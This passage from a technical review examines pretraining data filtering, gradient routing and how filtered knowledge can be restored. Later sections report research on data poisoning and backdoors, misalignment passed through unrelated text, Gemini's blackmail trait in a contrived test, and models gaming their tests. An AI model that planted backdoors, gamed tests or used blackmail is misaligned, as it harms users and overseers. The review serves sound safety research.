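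The researchers suggest that a model trained with token removal only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, whereas recognising abuse is harder because insults consist mostly of words the model has seen in harmless contexts. In a further test, small token-filtered models separated medical from other text about as well as an unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse a whole removed subject, but would struggle to make it refuse only the dangerous part. If the model relies on words being unfamiliar, it might also refuse harmless questions that use rare words, but the experiment did not test this.

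### Confining a subject to removable weights

All these filters depend on finding the dangerous text. Gradient routing is an alternative that can tolerate more misses. Ordinary training adjusts every weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. With gradient routing, text that a classifier has flagged changes mainly a small reserved set of weights, which the developer deletes after training.

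A page that the classifier misses can change any weight. But once the reserved weights start to specialise in a subject, they help to predict the missed page, so the other weights have less to learn from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, call this absorption. In one demonstration they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's activations, and that dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

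The researchers tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million weights by removing children's stories that mentioned forests or trees. When they labelled only some of these stories, it removed more of the subject than filtering did. It also raised the loss on other stories, and routing more text raised that loss further. The results were sensitive to the settings. In a model with 700 million weights, they routed 20 words related to virology. At first, deleting the reserved weights harmed the model's performance more on ordinary web text than on dangerous biology. After brief retraining on web text and two dangerous documents, the loss remained 0.18 higher on dangerous biology and 0.03 higher on web text.

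Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version. Flagged text changes only the reserved weights. Clearly harmless text passes through the model with those weights switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text in between trains the model normally. In a model with 64 million weights trained on English and Spanish stories, the team tried to remove Spanish while leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unflagged. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens. The share that leaked through was smaller in larger models, although the 64-million-weight model was the largest in this comparison.

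In their Wikipedia experiment, which aimed to remove biology, the method removed more of it than either document filter and preserved more medicine and chemistry than the strict one. Reversing the removal took as much further training as with the strict filter, and seven times as much as with RMU. The method lowered general ability to that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation. In principle, the same training run also yields a second model for trusted biologists, which keeps the reserved weights. But with the settings that removed biology best, that model knew only as much biology as an ordinary one trained with 15% of the computation. Looser settings raised this to 70%, but deleting the reserved weights then left more biology behind.

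Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject, and the developer can switch modules on or off for different users. GRAM needed one training run, whereas separate filtered models would have needed five. With accurate labels, GRAM removed about as much as filtering. With labels for only half the data, GRAM removed more than filtering. The filtered model still knew as much about the removed subjects as an unfiltered model trained with 85% of the computation, compared with 60% for GRAM.

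In the main experiment, each of the four modules added about 10% to the size of the layers it was built into, about 40% in total. Training also became more complicated. Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training would preserve the separation between modules. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, describes the results as preliminary and has not used GRAM in any production model. A developer would have to delete the dangerous modules before releasing open weights, because anyone with the full model could switch them back on.

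## Can the removed knowledge be restored?

When researchers have trained filtered models further, the models have regained some or all of the missing knowledge, often for less than $100 of computing. A user can also put the missing information in the prompt or let the model search for it. A capable model might also work out the missing facts from the general knowledge it still has, but few experiments have tested this. Filtering usually takes more training to undo than safeguards added after pretraining, but researchers disagree about how useful that delay is once the weights are public.

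### Retraining the Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether someone who downloaded one of their filtered models could restore the removed knowledge. They trained the models further on two passes through the biology papers behind WMDP, a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps (weight updates). The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology rose but ended well below the unfiltered model's. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, so the team reported a more than tenfold improvement.

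Outside researchers need to check developers' claims that a defence resists further training. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, developers of post-training defences often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but even the best of these defences last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them.

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues published an outside check of the filtered models, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They retrained the strong-filter model and the unfiltered one on dangerous-biology questions for 293 steps. The filtered model learned less, ending with 58.5% of its training questions correct, against 68.9% for the unfiltered model. But it reached 69.3% after preprocessing that took little compute and did not change its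 answers before retraining. Similar preprocessing could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance. They also prove that a model's ignorance can't guarantee slow learning, by constructing a simple model that has no information about the right answers but learns them in one step. Their experiment is weaker evidence than the proof. On held-out questions, the preprocessed filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%. Part of the gap may therefore have survived, although with three runs per model the difference could also be chance. The runs were also far shorter than those of O'Brien and colleagues, and used exam questions instead of papers.

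Many people fine-tune open-weight models for harmless reasons, such as teaching them a company's internal documents, and this can accidentally weaken a safeguard. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models on Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change, while circuit breaking, the post-training method used for comparison, quickly stopped working.

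### Why circuit breaking and filtering complement each other

Circuit breaking scrambles a finished model's processing of a subject. If a model read the veltrine recipe during pretraining, a question about veltrine after circuit breaking sends its activations in a useless direction, and the answer comes out garbled. But the weights that encode the recipe may have hardly changed. Further training on almost any text can weaken the small adjustment that causes the scrambling and make the recipe available again. Such training can't uncover the recipe in a model that never read it, because the weights don't encode it.

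If a user puts a recipe in the prompt, a filtered model can read it as easily as any other text. Circuit breaking can still interfere, because it disrupts the model's internal representations of the subject whether the information comes from the weights or the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried an attack that alters a model's activations directly. It was surprisingly effective at getting the filtered models to answer multiple-choice questions correctly, but it failed on cloze questions. They suspect the attack brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests rather than biological knowledge. Models that combined filtering with circuit breaking resisted the attack better than those with filtering alone.

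### Supplying the answer in the prompt

To test the second route, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The questions were meant to be trivial with the abstract, but answerable without it only by an expert. They asked the questions first without the abstracts ("closed-book") and then with them ("open-book").

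The filtered models did well on the open-book questions. Models that also had circuit breaking tended not to answer correctly even when given the answer. The team then combined the attacks by retraining the models and giving them the abstracts. None of the defences withstood this, probably because the retraining undid the scrambling from circuit breaking and the abstracts supplied the knowledge that filtering had removed.

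A search tool can supply such passages to a model automatically. In a footnote to the 2025 version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues suggested that this matters little, because a person with a search tool could find the same text without a model. Their argument is reasonable if finding the text is the hard part. But a capable model can also compare a hundred papers, find contradictions between them and suggest why an experiment failed, which a search engine can't do for an untrained user.

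The open-book result also calls into question whether filtering is worth the trouble. Even a perfect filter can't stop a model from using what it finds online, so a developer needs another safeguard, such as training the model to refuse or monitoring its output. If that safeguard works, it should also block answers from memory, which makes the filter redundant. This is a serious objection to filtering a closed model's data, although a filter would still provide a backup if someone got round the other safeguards or stole the weights. With an open-weight model, users can remove the refusals and the developer can't enforce monitoring, so filtering is one of the few defences available, even though the model can still use harmful information it finds online.

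### Protein models trained without viruses

The protein study by Maiwald and colleagues, published by the UK AI Security Institute on 26 October 2026, tested how durable filtering is in models of biology. The team trained models with the widely used ESM-2 design from scratch, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The full training set had about 49.5 million protein sequences. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms (4.8% of the total). The narrowest removed only proteins from virus families that infect humans (0.1%).

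Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins more in larger models. From the smallest model size to the largest, the score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when all viral proteins were removed from the training data. That is about 36% as much, with an uncertainty range of 13% to 60%. On non-viral proteins, both kinds of model improved by about 0.23. Another test measured how precisely the models' internal activity could be used to predict which parts of a protein touch when it folds, for parts far apart in its sequence. Filtering lowered precision on viral proteins by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million weights and by 2.8 points at 3 billion.

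The team then trained the filtered models on the viral sequences that the filter had removed, and their average performance caught up with the unfiltered models'. The most expensive case, restoring the largest model's ability to predict hidden amino acids, took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a specialised AI chip. At $4 an hour, that would have cost $47 to $79. The retraining used less than 0.5% as many tokens as pretraining. It also made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but at 650 million weights the loss was less than a tenth of the improvement on viral ones.

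Recovery took more computation in larger models. The amount needed for this task rose between three and six times from 650 million to 3 billion weights, a less than fivefold increase in size. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But if it kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model with 300 billion weights would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, which a determined group would pay, though a casual user might not.

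An earlier test showed that further training on viral genomes improved some dual-use abilities of Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the test had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it couldn't show how much of the lost ability the training had restored. The new study has matched filtered and unfiltered models, but only one training run for each combination of size and filter.

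### Why the studies disagree about durability

Much of the apparent contradiction between the protein study and *Deep Ignorance* comes from how the two teams describe similar amounts of training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the 10,000-step runs on the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost about $50, roughly as much as restoring their own largest model. They call this the price of reversing the language-model safeguard, but that is an overstatement, because the filtered language models still performed well below the unfiltered one when the runs ended. The language models did resist the attack better than the protein models, but almost anyone could afford to extend it.

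In a third comparison, *DETER* removed medical documents from the training data of a 1-billion-parameter language model, then trained the finished model on medical papers. The filtered model matched the unfiltered model's loss on such papers after only about 100,000 tokens. The table gives the estimated cost of this additional training, using Maiwald and colleagues' assumed price for an H100.

| What the filter removed | Weights | Test of recovery | Further training | Computing cost | Result |
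|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology | 6.9 billion | Exam questions | 305 million tokens | About $50 | Still well below the unfiltered model |
| Viral proteins | 3 billion | Predicting hidden amino acids | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | $47 to $79 | Caught up |
| Medicine | 1 billion | Loss on medical papers | 0.1 million tokens | Under 1 cent | Caught up |

The medical model was also a language model, so the contrast between text and proteins can't explain everything. How recovery is measured probably matters more. Loss on medical papers falls as soon as a model picks up their vocabulary and style, before it knows much medicine, but an exam question may depend on a fact that appears only once in 305 million tokens.

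The protein team also had nearly ideal data. They trained on the sequences that the filter had removed, most of which are in public databases and already labelled by organism, then tested the models on other viral proteins. But someone trying to restore a language model's knowledge of a dangerous procedure has to find the relevant text and judge its quality.

Training settings could matter too. The *DETER* team looked for the settings that restored each model fastest, while O'Brien and colleagues used one main configuration. With a more thorough search, they might have restored their models sooner.

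### Making the knowledge harder to relearn

O'Brien and colleagues thought that teaching a model false information might protect it better than leaving it ignorant. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous biology papers in two versions. One contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other changed the text radically and constantly referred to school-level cell biology. They then added these documents to midtraining.

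The false documents seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn the real material, but the team found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models use clues in the test questions. They also think that rewriting each paper separately produced scattered errors instead of a coherent false belief.

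*DETER* had more success with suppression during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered data, the researchers took one step in the opposite direction on the removed medical documents, to raise the model's loss on them. In their largest model, this increased the further training needed to recover the medical loss from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as much. In their smallest model, the increase was only threefold. Applying RMU to the largest filtered model after pretraining increased the training needed to only 0.15 million tokens.

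The extra resistance came with a loss on general text only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. The increase was larger for correct answers to biology questions, at 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone. Still, 2.09 million tokens is very little training. At the efficiency Maiwald and colleagues assume, a model of this size could process them on one H100 in about 40 seconds. Recovery on medical questions was slower, and the suppressed model was still worse at them than the filtered one when the longest runs ended.

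Other ways of keeping knowledge out of a model have also been harder to undo than unlearning after training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, token filtering was harder to undo than document filtering. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that knowledge removed by deleting GRAM's removable modules was about as hard to restore through retraining as knowledge removed by filtering.

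### Is expert data the bottleneck?

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not much training. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. They argued that an attacker might instead struggle to get good training data. Creating WMDP had cost more than $200,000, and its contents were fairly harmless. A collection of dangerous text could take more expertise to assemble, and they thought the data might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars.

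The $200,000 is a poor guide to that cost, because it also paid for the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. More fundamentally, a filter can remove only what the developer had already collected, and when the source is a public web crawl, the removed pages usually remain online. An unfiltered model wouldn't have learned unpublished techniques from the web either. So the hard part for an attacker is finding the right documents and recognising which of them are reliable. That work could still stop many people, and O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a dataset affects the result.

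Protein data are so easy to get that Maiwald and colleagues did not include the cost of finding them in their estimate. They suggest controlling access to the most dangerous sequences or to the models. Their results give some support for controlling the data. When they removed only some virus families from the training data, the models got worse mainly at those families, so restricting a small set of sequences might limit what models can do with them without harming other research.

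Lack of skill is now less of a barrier to restoring removed knowledge. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that language models can help people remove the safeguards from open-weight biological models. It describes data filtering as slowing or deterring attackers without blocking them outright.

Early publicity for *Deep Ignorance* was more optimistic than the paper itself. In a University of Oxford (2025) announcement, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper recommended combining filtering with other defences.

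In autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work, wrote that the paper had been too optimistic. O'Brien now thinks it should have stressed that filtering prevents a model from learning the removed information but is insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can retrain them or supply the information in the prompt. O'Brien also withdrew the reasoning in the footnote about search tools, which had assumed that models would remain as limited as the chatbots of summer 2025. O'Brien's own work had become a counterexample, because many Claude agents running experiments around the clock were an enormous help even to someone who already knew how to code.

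This reassessment changes what the measurements imply for someone deciding whether to release a model's weights, though the measurements themselves still stand. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve. A robust defence would have to stop an open-weight model from learning the dangerous subject later or reasoning about it in a prompt, and O'Brien thinks scaling up known methods won't achieve this without new science.

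### Working it out from general knowledge

The third route, inference, needs neither retraining nor the missing documents. In the discussion of O'Brien's online summary of the paper, one reader argued that a model could infer dangerous instructions from first principles. A model trained without the veltrine recipe would still have been trained on chemistry, so someone could ask for a gas with the same properties without naming it. The remaining data might also contain what the reader called "shadows" of the recipe, such as news reports about poisonings, novels that mention the gas and papers on similar compounds.

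If this is right, the knowledge and reasoning that let a model reconstruct the recipe also make it useful to chemists. A developer could prevent reconstruction only by removing most of chemistry from the training data or by making the model worse at solving problems. Another reader thought that a model so easily kept ignorant of weapons can't be very intelligent. If so, *Deep Ignorance* succeeded partly because its models were weak.

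The first reader conceded that language models had so far been bad at this sort of invention, but that is much less reassuring now that models are far better at reasoning. A better reason for reassurance is that filtering had a larger effect on larger models in several experiments, including the protein study. If larger models were filling the gaps by themselves, the difference between filtered and unfiltered models should have shrunk with size. However, these models had at most 5 billion weights, the tests mostly measured prediction, and none of them gave a strong model an hour to reason about a problem.

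The protein results support both sides. A model trained without one virus family didn't learn much about it from the others, which suggests that some knowledge has to come from specific data. But in another experiment, the team trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, all of which the filter had allowed. Its score for predicting the effects of viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before any such training. An unfiltered model given the same training was still 0.091 ahead, so the filtered model had regained only part of what it lacked. The chess models of Marosi and Antal, which handled check fairly well without any examples of it in training, are further evidence that skills can carry over.

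Reconstruction is also less reliable than recall. A model might work out from general theory how to make veltrine, but it may not be able to work out which impurity ruins the reaction or how long the product keeps. People learned many such details by trial and error. A model without these details would have to guess, and a user without training couldn't tell which guesses were wrong. This advantage of filtering shrinks if the model can search for the missing details or help the user run experiments.

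Some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to remove them cleanly. Anthropic lists this as an open problem for both filtering and GRAM. Cybersecurity is a likely case, because much of the skill needed to find a flaw in a program is also needed to fix it. O'Brien thought it could be difficult to filter out knowledge of cyberattacks without harming ordinary software engineering, but had expected the same difficulty in biology.

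*Deep Ignorance* tested only small base models, so it could not show whether strong reasoning models can work out the removed knowledge. A direct test would give the same indirect problems to two strong reasoning models that differ only in whether their pretraining data was filtered. Both would have plenty of time to think and no access to search. Experts would then judge whether the filtered model's plans would work. If the removed subject were a harmless specialised technique, researchers could publish the results in full.

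## What harmful influence can pass through a filter?

A safety filter classifies each document by its content, so even an accurate filter can let harmful influence through. An attacker may need to get only a few hundred documents past it to poison a model. Text with harmless content can pass on habits of the model that wrote it, or contain hints from which a model can infer a fact deleted from the training data. Most of the evidence on poisoning below comes from pretraining. The other findings come from fine-tuning, which starts from a finished model and uses far less data, so they may not all apply to pretraining.

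### Poisoning with a few hundred documents

Data poisoning means planting text in a training set to change how the model behaves. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests don't include the trigger, so they don't reveal the backdoor. Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

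Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

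If an attacker plants N documents and the filter has recall r, then N(1 − r) get through. At 98% recall, which the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist reached on labelled test sets, an attacker would have to plant 12,500 documents for 250 to survive. At HarmFormer's 81%, about 1,300 would be enough. Someone who can generate web pages automatically could plant either number. These figures assume that planted pages are as easy to catch as ordinary harmful ones, and recall would be much lower on pages written to look harmless. Checking the flagged documents by hand would not help much, because harmless pages would far outnumber the planted ones.

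The gibberish attack is probably easier to stop than this suggests, because a quality filter would discard many pages of random tokens. It is also unclear whether such a small attack would affect a finished assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, and further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

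*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted in pretraining survived clean post-training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. After pretraining, the poisoned models' average benchmark scores were within a point of the clean models'. But the poison made up 0.1% of the data, about 600 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model. An attacker may still be able to poison that much, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that manipulating Wikipedia could poison 0.27% of a common pretraining dataset.

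Experiments on fine-tuning also give mixed results. Souly and colleagues again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* found that larger models were more susceptible to small amounts of harmful data. But in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

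An attacker could also target the filter. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that a small, constant number of poisoned examples can put a backdoor in a safety classifier, however large its training set.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Developers train many models on text that other models wrote. In subliminal learning, a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through text that has nothing to do with the trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a teacher that it loved owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student, built from the same model, on those numbers. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, as recounted in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Misaligned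 teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

One explanation is that the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student that starts from the same weights can match those numbers by shifting its own activations in a similar direction, which also makes it favour owls.

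Gisler and colleagues tested whether a model's preference can pass to another model through ordinary language. They told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model rejected unfaithful paraphrases, and a keyword filter removed traces of the animal. Student models trained on these paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often and eagles 11 points more often than students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The effects for elephants and wolves were under 3 points, and the result for owls could be due to chance. Preference for dolphins rose by 18 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins, and in either case a filter that classified every sentence correctly would have removed nothing.

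Word lists can fail in a similar way. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained a student model to imitate a teacher but masked the loss on words from the list Google used to filter C4. Five toxic words on the list still became at least a thousand times more likely in the student's output.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In its experiments, training all the weights eliminated the effect, and testing with a different prompt from the one used in training usually weakened or eliminated it. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found clear transfer in only one of four models, and none for a more complex belief, that AI is superior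 to humans.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, give a different account. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with the smallest LoRA adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning could also transfer the preference if the student trained on far more new examples, but repeating a small set did not have the same effect.

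Pretraining changes all of a model's weights, which should weaken subliminal learning, but it also uses an enormous amount of data, which could strengthen it. The effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, which is a better reason to doubt that it carries over to pretraining. A new model starts from random weights, so it shares no base with the older models that wrote some of its text. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different base models. They also report that stronger cases from a related experiment may depend on subtle traces of the trait that a careful reader can find. The risk is probably greatest in midtraining and post-training, when a developer may use text from a model built on the same base.

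### Inferring a deleted fact from hints

A filter can delete every statement of a fact and still leave evidence for it in other documents. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances from known cities to places with labels such as "City 50337". No training example revealed that this city was Paris, but each distance puts it on a circle around a known city, and several such circles cross near one point.

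During training, the model saw about 5,000 distances for each of five cities identified only by labels, all measured from places at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked which city a label stood for, it answered correctly 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning. It essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt, so it had probably inferred the cities during training. Monitoring a model's written reasoning would not reveal such an inference, and a filter that judges each document separately can't prevent it.

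The ability was unreliable in 2024. Models could define simple arithmetic functions after training only on their inputs and outputs, but did poorly when the data came from an unlabelled mixture of two functions. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to piece together anything dangerous. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o used facts from earlier training to work out which fictional chatbot had produced a piece of text, while the smaller GPT-4o mini could not. Models have become much more capable since then, so the 2024 results are weak evidence of what a current model could infer.

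All these experiments used fine-tuning. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that pretraining could make inference harder, because the hints are scattered among irrelevant documents, or easier, because the data are more varied. The experiment also made inference easier by supplying thousands of clean hints about a single fact. A dangerous procedure has many steps, and the web may contain only a few hints about each.

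### Why deleting examples failed for Gemini

In June 2026 Google DeepMind reported that most safety-relevant traits of its Gemini models seemed to come from the combination of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning on example answers. In a follow-up, Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated why filtering those answers often fails to remove a trait. They studied three:

- **Negative emotion:** how much distress Gemini expressed when a user kept telling it that it was wrong.
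- **Date confusion:** how often it doubted that the year was 2026 when summarising documents from that year.
- **Blackmail:** how often it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

The researchers took the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3. The model showed date confusion and blackmail when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but both traits largely disappeared when the researchers used the answers in Olmo's original training data, which came from other models. The prompts were the same, so the difference must have come from the answers. Negative emotion fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, whichever model supplied the answers.

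They then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 examples, one of the two answers mentioned a date. When they replaced Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's, the date confusion disappeared, even though they kept Gemini's answers to all the other prompts. Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 examples that involved role-play. The researchers think that related behaviour in the remaining Gemini answers made up for the deleted ones. A replacement answer also shows the model what to do instead.

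They considered seven explanations for why filtering fails:

1. Mild examples of the trait escape the filter, and the model generalises from them to stronger forms.
2. The trait passes through subliminal learning.
3. The fine-tuning data make the model adopt a Gemini character that it learned about in pretraining.
4. The model infers from the remaining answers what kind of assistant would give them, and that assistant has the trait.
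5. The prompts don't cover the tested situation, so the model falls back on habits from pretraining.
6. Certain prompts cause strange behaviour whatever the answers are.
7. Pretraining fixes the trait so firmly that no fine-tuning data can remove it.

For date confusion and blackmail, the effect of changing the answers is evidence against the last three explanations. Subliminal learning is also unlikely because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. A simple version of the third explanation fits poorly because the three traits behaved differently. The experiments could not distinguish between mild examples and an inferred character as explanations.

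Using Gemini's answers for just 89 safety-related prompts, less than 1% of the set, made blackmail more common. A filter would therefore need very high recall to remove this influence, and it is unclear which examples it should look for.

These results apply most directly to text from a single model, because the text that remains after filtering still reflects the same character. Web pages have millions of authors, so the pages left after filtering are less likely to share such a consistent pattern. This difference will shrink as developers add more model-written text to pretraining. The findings also suggest that rewriting a page may change a model's propensity more than removing the page would, though nobody has run the same comparison in pretraining.

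### When clean data strengthen the poison

Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned small models in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) and found that the effect of a dataset can also depend on what a developer mixes with it.

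Researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the instruction. A new student trained on the combined lists answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

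The result was similar for a harmful trait. In the poisoned examples, a model was told to care only about passing its tests, and it gamed them. A student trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when given the same instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When clean examples replaced 80% of the poisoned ones, the rate rose to 15.7%.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the model can associate German with either. It tends to choose the task, and ordinary conversation then brings out no German. The clean lists show the same task without any German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In their formula, the share of the trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger is

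L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. The researchers chose these constants to illustrate the pattern, so the close match with the German experiment is not independent evidence for the formula.

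A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by fine-tuning a model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then accidentally create a backdoor by mixing it with clean data. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, where poison is always mixed with other text. Most of that text may be too different from the poison to have this effect. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, extra clean text made little difference either way.

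### Checks that look beyond content

Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each piece of text and testing that model for unwanted traits. The Gemini experiments support this, because the choice of teacher model mattered more than deleting particular examples. These checks are practical for text that a developer generates, but a web crawl rarely shows who or what wrote a page. Tests of the teacher can also miss a backdoor if nobody knows the trigger.

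Clarke and colleagues propose that developers who mix data from several sources remove features that identify the source, such as a distinctive template. They have not tested this, but it is plausible because the German backdoor disappeared when they removed the names from all the examples.

Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, would stop an attacker who posts the same page 250 times. It would probably have missed the documents used by Souly and colleagues, whose opening passages and gibberish differed. The documents shared a trigger, but a phrase that occurs in 250 documents looks much like a rare surname or product code.

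Attribution methods trace a behaviour back to the training examples that contributed most to it. In *Concept Influence* (2026), these methods identified small parts of post-training datasets that caused much of the bad behaviour, and removing those parts reduced it. The paper suggests that removing whole groups of related examples may be more reliable than removing single ones. But Google DeepMind points out that attribution usually estimates the effect of deleting a few examples, and that this effect will be close to zero if any large enough part of the data can produce the trait on its own.

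The resources attribution requires also matter, since pretraining involves hundreds of millions of documents. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers should judge attribution by whether it improves pretraining decisions more than other methods that use the same resources. Attribution also needs a known behaviour to trace, so it is better suited to explaining a fault someone has noticed than to finding a backdoor whose trigger nobody has typed.

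## How is safety material added to pretraining data?

Developers can label or rewrite harmful text instead of removing it, or add new text that shows a refusal and the reasons for it. The most thorough experiment combined all three methods. After harmless fine-tuning, the resulting model complied with 8.4% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for an ordinary model, and average benchmark scores hardly changed. But fine-tuning on harmful answers undid this protection.

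### Labels for good and bad sentences

Conditional training is a form of tagging that labels good text as well as bad. When the model is in use, the developer starts every output with the good label. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried this on models with 124 million weights and 3.3 billion training tokens, both tiny by current standards. They wanted the models to avoid toxic language, personal data such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide.

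Software scored every sentence or line of code and labeled anything below a threshold as bad. In the ship fumigator's memoir, the sentences about rats and weevils would be labeled good and the insults bad. A toxicity classifier would probably also pass the veltrine recipe because it is politely worded, so catching it would take a second classifier.

If xⁱ is sentence i of a document and cⁱ is its label, training maximises

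Σ [log p(cⁱ | all earlier text) + log p(xⁱ | cⁱ, all earlier text)]

The second term is the ordinary training objective, with the label added to the model's input. Korbak and colleagues compared this method with four other ways of using the same scores.

| Method | Treatment of bad text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Label it as bad | Best overall compromise |
| Filtering | Drop documents with a low average score | Best on code style, but a larger loss of capability on two tasks |
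| Unlikelihood training | Lower the probability of its words | Good on toxicity, poor on the other two |
| Reward-weighted regression | Give it less weight in training | Little improvement |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Weight it by how its score compares with a prediction | Little improvement |

Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the models' output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Compared with ordinary training, it did slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage but worse at writing working programs. On one of the two programming measures, only filtering matched ordinary training.

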